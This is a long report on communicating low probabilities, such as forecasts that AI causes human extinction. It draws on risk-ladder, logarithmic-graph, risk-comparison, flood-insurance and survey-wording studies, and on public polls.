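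People rated the risk at 39 out of 100 with the linear ladder and 40 with the logarithmic one, and their worry was also similar. This seems to contradict the radon and asbestos experiments. The difference may be that homeowners who didn't know whether 15 fibres per litre was a lot had to rely on its position on the ladder, while people who read "12%" could rely on the number. The survey has usable results on position only for the 12% risk, because an error in the picture spoiled those for 0.1%, which is closer to most estimates of AI risk.

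The logarithmic ladder did worse in interviews. Of 29 people, including health professionals, 21 found it confusing or unfair, and one complained that the 12% "has been manipulated to look higher". In the survey, trust averaged 4.2 out of 7 for the linear ladder and 4.0 for the logarithmic one. Freeman's team describes this difference as not statistically significant in its results but as significant in its discussion. By the usual standard it is not significant, so the survey only weakly supports the interviewees' suspicions.

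Other results from the study suggest that the scale matters less than the information that accompanies the number. In one experiment, people read about a healthy 30-year-old man with a 20% risk of death and an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition whose risk was 0.1%. They judged the older man to be in more danger, although his stated risk was 200 times smaller. If people judge AI risk in a similar way, readers with a strong impression of what AI can do may rely on that impression instead of the stated probability.

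Some interviewees also worried that people would take green at the low end to mean they needn't take precautions. Three of eight people misread comparisons with other people's risk, for instance by taking "75% of people have a higher risk than you" to mean a 75% risk. A chart that shows where a forecast falls among experts' forecasts could cause the same mistake, with readers taking "75% of experts gave a higher figure" to mean a 75% chance of extinction.

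In the final survey, 2,500 people compared five designs and preferred those with a visual scale. The scale didn't clearly improve their understanding, perhaps because the text already gave the number. Freeman's group recommends a linear scale that stops at a sensible maximum, with an explanation of who faces that level of risk. That works for COVID-19, where a person's risk rarely exceeds 30%, but there is no agreed maximum for AI risk.

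### Logarithmic graphs of COVID-19

In 2020, newspapers gave millions of people practice with logarithmic scales by using them to plot COVID-19 cases and deaths. If deaths double every week, they form a steepening curve on a linear graph but a straight line on a logarithmic one. Epidemiologists like logarithmic graphs because the line bends only when the growth rate changes.

Most people misread the logarithmic graph. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 Americans total deaths on a linear or logarithmic scale and asked which of two weeks had seen the larger increase. About 84% answered correctly from the linear graph and 41% from the logarithmic one. For an invented disease, where people couldn't draw on the news, the figures were 92% and 10%. So few correct answers suggest that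 people saw the line flatten and concluded that fewer people were dying, rather than guessing. People who saw the linear graph also made better forecasts of deaths a week later.

The evidence on policy is much less consistent. Romano's team reports that people who saw the linear graph were more worried about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but were less supportive of closing them in the first place and of wearing masks. Ryan and Evers (2021) found a simpler pattern in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*. In an earlier version of the paper, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, people who saw the logarithmic graph thought COVID-19 was less dangerous, supported policies against it less, and were less willing to take precautions themselves. Education weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

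In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) divided 2,500 Canadians into groups that saw a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. All three groups showed similar support for the order to stay at home and made similar predictions of when people would return to work.

Part of the disagreement comes from the analysis. The policy effects Romano and colleagues report appear only after adjusting for participants' other answers, including how well they understood the graph. Since the scale changed understanding, this adjustment can create differences that the graphs didn't cause. In their unadjusted comparisons, neither worry nor any of the policy answers differed significantly between the two groups, which is close to the Canadian result.

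The Canadian experiment was also less able to detect an effect, because 54% of participants gave the stay-at-home order the highest possible score. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen many such graphs. In early April the Canadian logarithmic graph was also still climbing in a fairly straight line, while the American one, two weeks later, had begun to flatten, which could have suggested that the worst was over. None of this invalidates Ryan and Evers's result, so a logarithmic graph may well reduce support for action in some conditions, but the evidence that it confuses people is stronger.

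### Plotting estimates of AI risk

Readers of a logarithmic COVID-19 graph have to interpret the slope of a line, whereas readers of a logarithmic chart of AI estimates have to interpret the distance between points that each represent a forecast. Experiments with the COVID-19 graphs therefore don't show how people would read the AI chart, but they suggest that readers are likely to mistake equal distances for equal differences in probability.

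The next table gives the heights of four estimates on two charts, each 100 millimetres tall. The linear chart runs from 0 to 100%, and the logarithmic chart runs from 1 in 10 million to 100%. The estimates have different deadlines, which a published chart would have to label.

| Estimate | Height on the linear chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Turner (33%) | 33 mm | 93 mm |
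| AI experts' median (3%) | 3 mm | 78 mm |
| Superforecasters' median (0.4%) | 0.4 mm | 66 mm |
| Thorstad (1 in 5 million) | 0.00002 mm | 4 mm |

On the linear chart, height is proportional to probability, so it is also proportional to the expected number of deaths from extinction. Readers can see that Turner's estimate is about eleven times the experts' and that all four are well short of certainty. But the superforecasters' 0.4% is no thicker than the axis and looks the same as Thorstad's estimate, which is 20,000 times smaller. People who already treat small risks as zero would see the chart as confirming their view.

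The logarithmic chart separates all four and shows how widely opinions differ. It also puts a 3% risk more than three-quarters of the way up, where a hurried reader may mistake it for a likely event. The designer can raise it further by extending the bottom of the scale, which has no natural end. Extending the chart down to one in a trillion would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 66 to 80 millimetres. On a linear chart, the designer can raise the estimates by lowering the top of the scale. Cutting it off at 5% would put the experts' estimate at 60 millimetres. A logarithmic chart also cannot show the answers of the few superforecasters who said exactly zero, because zero is infinitely far down.

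Adding time to the logarithmic chart would bring back the problem with the COVID-19 graphs. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI were 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The line would rise 35 millimetres in the first 20 years and 16 in the next 50, so the danger would seem to be levelling off. In percentage points, however, the estimated risk grows almost five times as fast per year after 2050 as before it.

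For a briefing about the two main medians, a pair of static icon arrays with 4 and 30 coloured symbols out of 1,000 avoids logarithms. A logarithmic chart is worth using only when the audience also needs to see the very low estimates. It should print the probability beside every point and label each step "ten times more likely". *Is my visualization better than yours?*, another study of COVID-19 graphs, used small marks between the labelled values because these are especially important on a logarithmic axis. Romano and Sotis (2020), in *People do not understand logarithmic graphs used to visualize COVID-19*, advise the media to use a linear scale or at least to show both. With AI estimates, a linear chart beside the logarithmic one would let readers see that a point three-quarters of the way up the logarithmic axis can still mean 3%.

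## Experiments with familiar comparisons and longer time horizons

Anyone who charts an AI estimate beside other risks has to choose which risks to include and the period over which to count them. Researchers have tested both choices, mostly using the risks from chemical plants, asbestos and floods. None of the experiments in this section is about AI.

### The chemical-plant experiments

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) studied what makes people sensitive to differences between very small risks. They told laypeople how likely a serious accident at a chemical plant was and tested whether they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

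When given only a number, people mostly couldn't distinguish between small probabilities. Sunstein reports that the average insurance premium people would pay was the same whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. If payments had followed expected loss, the first group would have offered 100 times as much as the third. Premiums were also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Each participant saw only one probability, so no individual gave inconsistent answers.

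Thorstad's 1 in 5 million falls within the range of the first set. The superforecasters' 0.4% is somewhat above the highest value in the second set, and the AI experts' 3% is about 20 times that value, so the experiments are weaker evidence of how people would respond to those two estimates.

Kunreuther's team then compared the plant with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents. They concluded that people can judge differences between low probabilities only with fairly rich context. People needed scenarios that sat at known points on the probability scale and evoked their own feelings of risk. A communicator might describe one drive that is more dangerous than living near the plant and one that is less dangerous, with enough detail about the road and the weather for readers to sense the difference. A risk ladder shows such comparisons in a graphic, usually with less detail.

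Kunreuther and colleagues explain their results by evaluability, a concept from Hsee and colleagues. A quantity is hard to evaluate without something to compare it with. Most shoppers who read that a camera's sensor measures 370 square millimetres can't tell whether that is good, but they learn something when they see a rival with 860. Similarly, "1 in 100,000" and "1 in 10 million" both sound small, so people who see only one of them react to "small".

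Two other findings fit this account. In the British COVID-19 surveys, Freeman and colleagues found that comparisons seemed to help people judge the lowest risks. People's reactions to percentages and to counts also differed less when they had more context, as expected if people rely on a number's format when they have little other information.

Seeing two risks together doesn't make people respond in proportion to the size of each. Sunstein describes a survey in which the same respondents considered several risks of death, and more than 40% would pay no more to remove a much larger risk than a smaller one. In another survey, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, though the first cut is three times as large. These payments were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with real money. In *Human decision making in black swan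 situations*, Perfors and Van Dam put participants' bonuses at stake, with chances as low as 1 in 10,000 of losing everything. People still mostly didn't register differences between tiny probabilities.

If a briefing prints 0.4% beside 3%, readers will probably rank the two correctly, but they may not treat the second as seven or eight times as large as the first.

### Objections to comparing risks

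Comparisons have a bad reputation because officials and companies have often used them to tell people to stop worrying. The psychologist Fischhoff (1995) included the tactic in a half-joking history of his field, as a stage at which experts thought all they had to do was "show them that they've accepted similar risks". The reasoning is faulty because people accept a risk in light of its benefits and the alternatives. Someone who accepts the danger of driving to get to work doesn't have to accept an equal danger that brings them nothing.

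Whether people can choose to avoid a risk also matters. Drivers can slow down or take the train, but a person who never uses AI would still die if AI caused human extinction. *Appendix B* (titled *Appendix B Tables List* online), part of a 1988 manual for chemical plant managers, warns that comparing a plant's risks with smoking or driving without a seatbelt is seldom appropriate or successful, even when the comparison is technically accurate.

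Sandman (2004), in *How to Do Risk Comparisons*, argues that risks differ in how dangerous they are to one person now, in what they could do to a whole society, and in how much dread or anger they cause. A comparison normally covers only one of these. For extinction, the part left out is enormous. A person thinking only of their own survival could treat a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of dying on the roads and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction as equal, but a government couldn't. The individual's view can mislead officials even about ordinary risks. Sunstein notes that a person may sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk, but that a regulator should pay attention if 200 million people face it, because that means 400 expected deaths.

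Speakers can also pick the comparison that suits them, since accurate comparisons can leave very different impressions. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is more than 1,000 times the chance that lightning strikes a given American this year, but slightly less than the chance of throwing three sixes with three dice.

The lightning comparison also wrongly sets 78 years of one risk against a single year of the other. Over 78 years, a yearly risk of 1 in 280,000 adds up to about 1 in 3,600, and the ratio between the two risks falls from more than 1,000 to about 14. Trevena and colleagues recommend giving the time interval with any stated chance, as in "every year 10 in 100 people", and a comparison needs the same interval for both risks.

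Sandman's *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (1993) offers a checklist for spotting slanted comparisons. It covers whether the comparison risk is more natural, voluntary or familiar than the one under discussion, and whether the speaker has included any smaller risks. A company that compares its emissions only with bigger dangers is probably trying to win an argument. The chemical-plant experiments also support including smaller risks, but for a different reason, which is that readers need reference points along the scale to see where a risk falls.

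### What happened when researchers tested the objections

*Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Sandman and Slovic, 2001, online edition), a manual for plant managers, ranks comparisons by how acceptable its authors expected the public to find them. Comparisons of the same risk at two different times are among the highest ranked. The section "Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons" warns that audiences are more likely to see the lowest-ranked kinds as manipulative, because using them seems like deciding for the public whether a risk is acceptable.

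This ranking was an informed guess. In its first test, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four diverse groups to judge 14 example statements from the manual and found no correlation between the groups' judgements and the predicted ranking. People even rated comparisons between unrelated risks fairly well, though critics had objected to such comparisons for years.

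Slovic and Covello, who had co-written the manual, replied with Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They pointed out that Roth's participants had imagined advising a plant manager in a calm community, and that the statement about unrelated risks said its only purpose was to put the risk in context, without claiming that a small risk was therefore acceptable. They expected such comparisons to do worse with an angry or distrustful audience.

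In their own experiment, 117 people acted as jurors in a mock trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All the jurors read that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million students over a lifetime. A second group also read a table of larger lifetime risks, including 11 per million from eating peanut butter daily and 170 per million from a daily diet drink with saccharin, and a statement from a defence expert that he would have no concern about sending his own family there. A third group read all of this and then a critic's reply.

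| What jurors read | Number of jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The estimate, the table and the defence expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of the above and the critic's reply | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons reassured people, but the critic's reply cancelled the effect completely. The critic argued that accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, and that the children gained nothing from the asbestos and hadn't chosen to be exposed to it. But the critic also questioned the accuracy of the asbestos estimate, so the experiment can't show which argument worked. It also can't separate the table's effect from that of the expert's reassurance, because the second group read both. The first group provides better evidence about the table, which they saw after giving their answers.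 Of those 30 people, 21 then lowered their risk rating and none raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty.

The jurors' verdicts changed less than their sense of the risk's size, as one would expect if comparisons show people how large a risk is but leave them to judge whether it is acceptable. If the public argument about AI works like the trial, a developer's reassuring comparison will reassure people only until a critic answers it. A communicator who only wants to show how large 0.4% is may do better, particularly if they state that aim.

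Sandman later conceded, in a note to the online manual by Covello and colleagues, that research "hasn't borne out all its seat-of-the-pants conclusions". He stands by the manual's advice on the worst comparisons, which are those between a danger that enrages people and one that doesn't. The mock trial provides some support for this advice. Neither experiment tested the most important objection in the case of extinction, which is that one person's death is a poor guide to the death of everyone.

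### How small yearly risks add up

People may dismiss a risk because they see it over too short a period. In a study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt. But someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips, which raises the chance of dying in a car accident to about 1%.

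If the chance of an event is p each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, provided that p stays the same and each year is independent of the others. The chance that the event happens at least once is whatever remains:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of 0.2% a year adds up to a total risk of 1 − 0.998^25, or about 4.9%, over 25 years. Simply adding the yearly risks gives nearly the same answer, 5%, but this shortcut fails when the total is large. For a risk of 1% a year over 200 years, it gives an impossible 200%, while the formula gives 87%.

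The formula can also convert a ten-year risk into a yearly one. A 10% risk over ten years leaves a 90% chance of avoiding the outcome. The yearly chance of avoiding it is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%. By the same method, Turner's one chance in three within ten years comes to about 4% a year. Campaigners would probably quote the ten-year figure because it is larger, and sceptics would probably quote the yearly one.

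### Experiments that stretched the horizon

Insurers and governments usually state flood risk per year, although people live in their homes for much longer. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested whether stating the risk over a longer period would lead more people to insure. In the basic experiment, participants started with $95 and could either give up 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. They made this choice 15 times and learned after each round whether the loss had occurred. One in 100 participants played for real money. Half of all participants read that the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and the other half read that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%, which describes the same risk.

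In the first round, the 26% version raised the share who paid for safety by 11.7 percentage points. When the researchers presented the choice as flood insurance, with each round as a year, the increase was 15.2 points. It was 12.5 points in a version where losses carried over between rounds. Raising the price of insurance to almost three times the expected loss didn't shrink the effect.

Among people from flood-prone American counties, the increase was only 5.7 points, perhaps because 72% of them already bought insurance when they saw the yearly figure. In this group, the effect also disappeared in the round after a flood, apparently because many insured people dropped their cover after being flooded.

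Otherwise the effect lasted through all 15 rounds. That is encouraging because in the grid experiment described earlier, students took more risks after seeing repeated good outcomes, even though the odds stayed on the screen. But the 15 "years" passed in a single online session, so nobody knows whether a cumulative figure would still influence a homeowner or a minister after 15 real years.

Even a five-year figure raised purchases by 14.1 points compared with the yearly figure. Figures for 10, 30 and 200 years raised them by 16 to 17 points, with no reliable difference among the four. Purchases dipped after the fifth round among people who had read the five-year figure and after the tenth among those who had read the ten-year figure, perhaps because some thought the danger had passed. An official who hears "10% within ten years" may likewise relax in year eleven.

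Chaudhry and colleagues also varied the percentage and the period separately. In their last experiment, 2,303 people read a cumulative probability between 1% and 87% over either 10 or 200 years. Each extra percentage point raised insurance purchases by about 0.4 points with the ten-year period and about 0.2 points with the 200-year period, so people did discount the longer horizon. But most of this discounting occurred at probabilities above 50%. Below that, people bought about as much insurance for either period, even though a 26% risk is about 3% a year over ten years and 0.15% a year over 200 years.

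This is a concern for anyone who quotes AI estimates, most of which are below 50%. Readers may respond to "3% by 2100" and "3% by 2035" in much the same way. A longer horizon can then raise concern simply by making the percentage bigger.

Showing both the yearly and the 30-year figure is a partial remedy. In the flood-prone sample, people who saw both bought insurance 3 percentage points more often than those who saw only the yearly figure, and 2.2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. Chaudhry's team infers that the 30-year figure misleads some people and gives others useful information.

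Evidence from sexual health is less favourable. Two studies in *Testing implicit assumptions and explicit recommendations* gave people either the chance of infection from a single incident or the cumulative chance. Both kinds of figure could make people feel less susceptible to chlamydia and less inclined to protect themselves, possibly because they had feared a higher number. Neither had any effect for HIV. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, 2025) found that most reviews of risk communication are about health, so the conflict with the flood results isn't a minor exception. The public may react to AI figures in the same way, since the median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%. Such a person might find 0.38% reassuring over any horizon.

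Using a longer time horizon would also help less for AI than for floods, because most AI estimates are already cumulative. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that a cumulative figure will change behaviour only if it is large enough that people don't ignore it, and they doubt that 1% over ten years is large enough.

### Why the yearly risk from AI may not be constant

Chaudhry and colleagues warn that real probabilities change over time, as flood risk does when the climate warms. The problem is much worse for AI because the danger depends on which systems exist, what people let them do and how well anyone can control them. All of these can change within months, while a river changes little from one year to the next.

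Forecasters' own answers imply that the yearly risk is not constant. The next table converts the 2022 tournament medians for extinction by AI into the average yearly risk in each period, assuming that humanity survives to the start of that period. The figures are approximate because the medians for different deadlines may come from different people.

| Period | Superforecasters, per year | AI experts, per year |
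|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 2022 to 2100, if constant | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

The yearly risk in the superforecasters' forecasts keeps rising, while in the experts' forecasts it is highest between 2030 and 2050. Someone who spread the superforecasters' 0.38% evenly over 78 years would get a risk of about 0.04% by 2030, nearly 400 times the superforecasters' actual forecast for that date.

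Extending a forecast beyond its deadline is worse. If Turner's 4% a year continued until 2100, the cumulative probability would reach 95%, but he has made no such forecast. He could consistently believe that the next decade is the dangerous one and that a civilisation which survives it will be fairly safe.

The risk could be even more concentrated than these periods suggest. Two advisers might both say 10% over ten years, but one thinks the danger is the same every year, while the other thinks nearly all of it will come when a company first puts AI in charge of designing its successors, whenever that happens. An annual figure of 1.05% describes only the first adviser's view, in which each year without a safety rule adds about one percentage point of risk. In the second adviser's view, delaying the rule adds almost no risk if it still arrives before that moment, but a rule that arrives afterwards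 would prevent almost none of the danger. The second adviser would also learn little from several quiet years.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk can also make the formula give the wrong total. The official in an earlier example thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Applying the formula to the average, 0.55%, gives a 42% risk over 100 years. The correct method is to apply the formula to each figure separately, which gives 63% and 9.5%, and then average the results, which gives about 36%. Using the average yearly risk overstates the total because surviving the early years is evidence that the lower figure was right.

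A yearly rate, like a count, can make a judgement look like a measurement. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on AI risk, argues that this is no reason to discard such numbers. It compares them with the odds available before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, when engineers had no large trials either, and says that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert opinion. This argument supports using a rough estimate but doesn't justify presenting it as a rate.

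Anyone converting a forecast honestly therefore has to state the original figure and its deadline, whose judgement it is, and how the risk is spread over time. A briefing on the superforecasters' estimate could read: "In 2022 the typical superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly, that would be about 1 in 20,000 a year, but the superforecasters placed almost none of the risk before 2030 and more than nine-tenths of it after 2050."

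## Surveys in which question wording changed the AI risk people reported

The experiments described so far gave people a probability and measured their reaction, whereas pollsters ask people to estimate the probability themselves. Answers about human extinction depend so much on the question that the same people can seem either very worried or almost unconcerned. These surveys asked about AI itself, so their results don't have to be extrapolated from medicine or insurance.

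### The survey beside the 2022 tournament

Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Bridget Williams's account of the project. The institute recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They answered some of the forecasters' questions in percentages. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

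The 2% estimate lay between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he first wondered what the institute had gained by asking the forecasters at all. But he also suspected that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000.

The institute therefore surveyed members of the same sample again and showed them a list of ten events with their probabilities. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

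| Extinction by 2100 | How people answered | Median | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | Percentage | 5% | 400 million |
| From any cause | 1 in X, after the examples | 1 in 15 million | about 530 |
| From AI | Percentage | 2% | 160 million |
| From AI | 1 in X, after the examples | 1 in 30 million | about 270 |

The two medians for AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, differ by a factor of 600,000. That is four times the factor separating the AI experts' median from the estimate of Thorstad, one of the firmest sceptics. A government would have reason to treat AI as an emergency if it believed the public's first answer, but could leave it to a few specialists if it believed the second.

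The lower answers are hard to accept at face value. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about one in a million. That is 15 times the respondents' median for extinction from any cause, which includes asteroids, so anyone who accepts Ord's figure must think the median is too low. The list of examples therefore didn't simply lead people to the correct answer, though this doesn't show that 5% is right.

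### Why the answers fell so far

One explanation is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Respondents who had just read "1 in 10 million" may have taken it as a hint about how to answer. The institute later tried a list without the rarest events, and several people chose the lowest remaining probability. At least some answers therefore depended on the list.

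Copying the presidency example can't explain the original medians, though. Both were below 1 in 10 million, so at least half the respondents gave a smaller probability than the one in that example.

Karger saw two ways to interpret the answers of people who chose the lowest number available. They may be badly calibrated, or they may just want to say the risk is very low. In the second case, they might write 1% on one form and 1 in 10 million on another without changing their minds, and neither number would be an estimate in the usual sense.

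Asking for a percentage may have pushed answers up. People mostly see percentages used for events that could go either way, such as elections, and odds used for long shots, such as lottery wins. They are also likely to think of whole percentages from 1 to 99, which leaves nothing between zero and 1%. But the respondents were able to give much smaller percentages, as their median of 0.001% for extinction by AI by 2030 shows.

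The format probably matters even when the examples stay the same, as it did when Persoskie and Downs asked people about other rare dangers. The 1-in-X effect may be part of the reason. If 1 in 1,000 feels like more than 0.1%, someone describing a remote possibility has to choose a bigger X. But that effect is modest in the experiments and is unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold difference.

Karger himself thinks that most people have little feel for probabilities such as one in a million, and that comparison examples will probably help. To illustrate, he asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the correct figure was around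 1 in 50,000.

Here the example raised the estimate and made it more accurate, but Rodriguez could draw on what she knew about allergies and storms. People have no similar knowledge to draw on when they estimate the risk that AI will destroy civilisation. Karger accepted that it is difficult to move from risks with a track record to risks without one. He suggested studying cases in between, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the rate.

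The survey can't show which explanation is right because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, testing two of the four possible combinations.

| Median for extinction by AI by 2100 | No examples | Examples that include very rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 2% | not tested |
| Answer as 1 in X | not tested | 1 in 30 million |

If the examples caused the drop, people who see the chance of death by lightning written as 0.0003% should also give tiny answers in percentages. If the format caused it, people should give tiny answers in the 1-in-X format even with no examples, or with only common ones such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a given number on a die. Using new respondents for each combination would also avoid a problem with the second survey, whose respondents had already answered once. Some may have thought that being asked again,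 with a list of remote possibilities, meant their first answer was too high.

### Whether experts would change their answers too

The institute hadn't tried the second method on AI experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. He said the public's results should make anyone who relies on the forecasters' figures cautious, because members of the public had given roughly the same figures and then abandoned them so easily.

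The effect is probably smaller among forecasters, because many of the experts had thought about AI risk for years and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave an estimate below Thorstad's 1 in 5 million, or zero, so the percentage format didn't confine them to whole numbers. But even a far smaller effect could matter. A shift by a factor of 600, one-thousandth of the public's, would turn the experts' 3% into 1 in 20,000.

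Karger recalled a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, discussed the probability that AI causes human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and leaned towards a lower risk, then put it at about 15%. That is five times the AI experts' median and, for extinction, implies 1.2 billion expected deaths. Karger took her answer as a sign that very smart people can be miscalibrated about unlikely events. She may equally have meant "probably not". A newspaper could quote the 15% accurately and still give readers the opposite impression from the one she intended.

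### The search for a better question

In 2023 the institute announced that it would look for better ways to elicit tiny probabilities. Morris (2023) set out two tests in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, whose title refers to the tournament by its abbreviation. Forecasters would have to avoid contradicting themselves about very unlikely events and make accurate forecasts in simulated worlds where the researchers knew the true odds. The institute was also considering asking people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

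Stan Pinsent, commenting on the plan, suggested asking the question in steps. Respondents would first choose a broad band, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This would make them think about the order of magnitude first, though the bands could also anchor their answers.

Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, thought the definition of extinction was part of the problem. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than about 5,000 people survived. He guessed that many forecasters were picturing the loss of 99% to 99.99% of the population. Even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people alive. He proposed asking about several levels of loss, so that forecasters would notice how much greater a loss extinction requires.

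By September 2024 Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment on the question. Researchers can check answers about risks such as lightning against real death rates, but they can't do this for extinction by AI. In forecasts from a few hundred people, some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. The institute does not appear to have published the findings.

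The outcome could affect how cautious governments should be. Morris reports that some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a government should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Pinsent objected that people who believe 0.000001% are much more likely to say 0.001% than the reverse, because they so rarely think about anything that improbable. If he is right, unreliable answers are a reason to lower the estimates. Neither side had data, and the public survey supports neither, because nobody knows which of its two medians is closer to what people believed.

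### Polls that use words or lists

Many pollsters avoid numbers and instead offer phrases such as "somewhat likely" or ask people to choose the most likely causes of extinction. Of the polls below, YouGov ran those that asked about the end of the human race or had people choose up to three causes. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, ran or reported the others.

| What people had to do | Who answered | Result for AI |
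|---|---|---|
| Rate how likely AI is to end the human race, with no deadline | Americans, 2023 | 44% said "somewhat" or "very" likely |
| Rate how likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years | Americans, 2023 | 46% said "not at all likely" |
| Give a percentage for extinction by AI by 2100 | Americans | Median 15%, most common answer about 1% |
| Choose the single likeliest cause of extinction from a list | Americans, 2023 | 4% chose AI |
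| Choose up to three causes from a list | British adults, 2023 | About 17% chose AI |
| Type the three likeliest causes in the next 100 years | British adults, 2024 | 9% named AI |

It would be a misuse of these polls to quote the first row as proof that almost half of Americans expect AI to wipe out humanity, or the fourth as proof that hardly anyone is worried. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war has an 11% chance would choose nuclear war from the list. When Americans had to choose one cause, 42% chose nuclear war, about ten times as many as chose AI. Yet in the tournament's public survey, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 2% for both AI and nuclear war.

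The verbal answers don't translate into probabilities either. In the YouGov poll of Americans, 70% said nuclear war was somewhat or very likely to end the human race, and 44% said the same of AI. Those figures add up to 114%, so if everyone rated both causes, at least 14% called both likely. They can't consistently have meant that each cause had a better-than-even chance of ending humanity, because humanity can end only once. Respondents also rated an asteroid impact as a likelier cause than AI, although Ord estimates the asteroid risk at one in a million. 80,000 Hours concluded that the public had a mix of more and less plausible concerns.

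Even when people answer in percentages, a summary of their answers can mislead. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Both figures fairly describe the same answers. The median was also more than seven times the 2% that the tournament's college graduates gave, although both groups answered in percentages. Differences between the samples may explain part of that gap.

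People are more likely to name AI when it is on a list. In its British survey, Rethink Priorities had 1,452 adults type their own answers, and nearly all gave three. YouGov's respondents chose about two causes each from a list, which should have lowered the share for every cause. The share for climate change was lower in the YouGov poll (38% compared with 58%), but the share for AI was almost twice as high. Some people may never think of extinction by AI until a pollster mentions it, and others may think of it but worry that it sounds silly. In an earlier open-ended survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which Rethink Priorities cites, 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

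Results from 2026 surveys are no more consistent. The median public estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey was 35%, but for an AI disaster far smaller than extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 70% among 89 attendees after the Harvard event, but that question was broader than extinction and assumed unimpeded AI development.

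### What a policymaker can learn from a poll

A policymaker can't learn from a poll how likely AI is to cause extinction, and a single poll is poor evidence even of how likely the public thinks it is. Respondents usually aren't rewarded for being right. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public forecast events that researchers could soon check. People who received no payment for accuracy did worse than those paid for being accurate or for predicting what superforecasters would say. Researchers can't tie the same payments to whether humanity survives until 2100.

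Changes over time are more informative if the pollster asks similar people the same question. If the share of British adults choosing AI from an identical list rose from 17% to 30%, the wording couldn't explain the rise. It would still be unclear whether more people thought extinction by AI was probable or had just heard more about it.

People's ranking of dangers also stays fairly stable when the question wording changes. Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics came ahead of AI in both British surveys, whether people typed their answers or chose from a list. A minister could reasonably infer that AI was not the first threat on most people's minds in 2023 and 2024, but not that the public considered the danger negligible.

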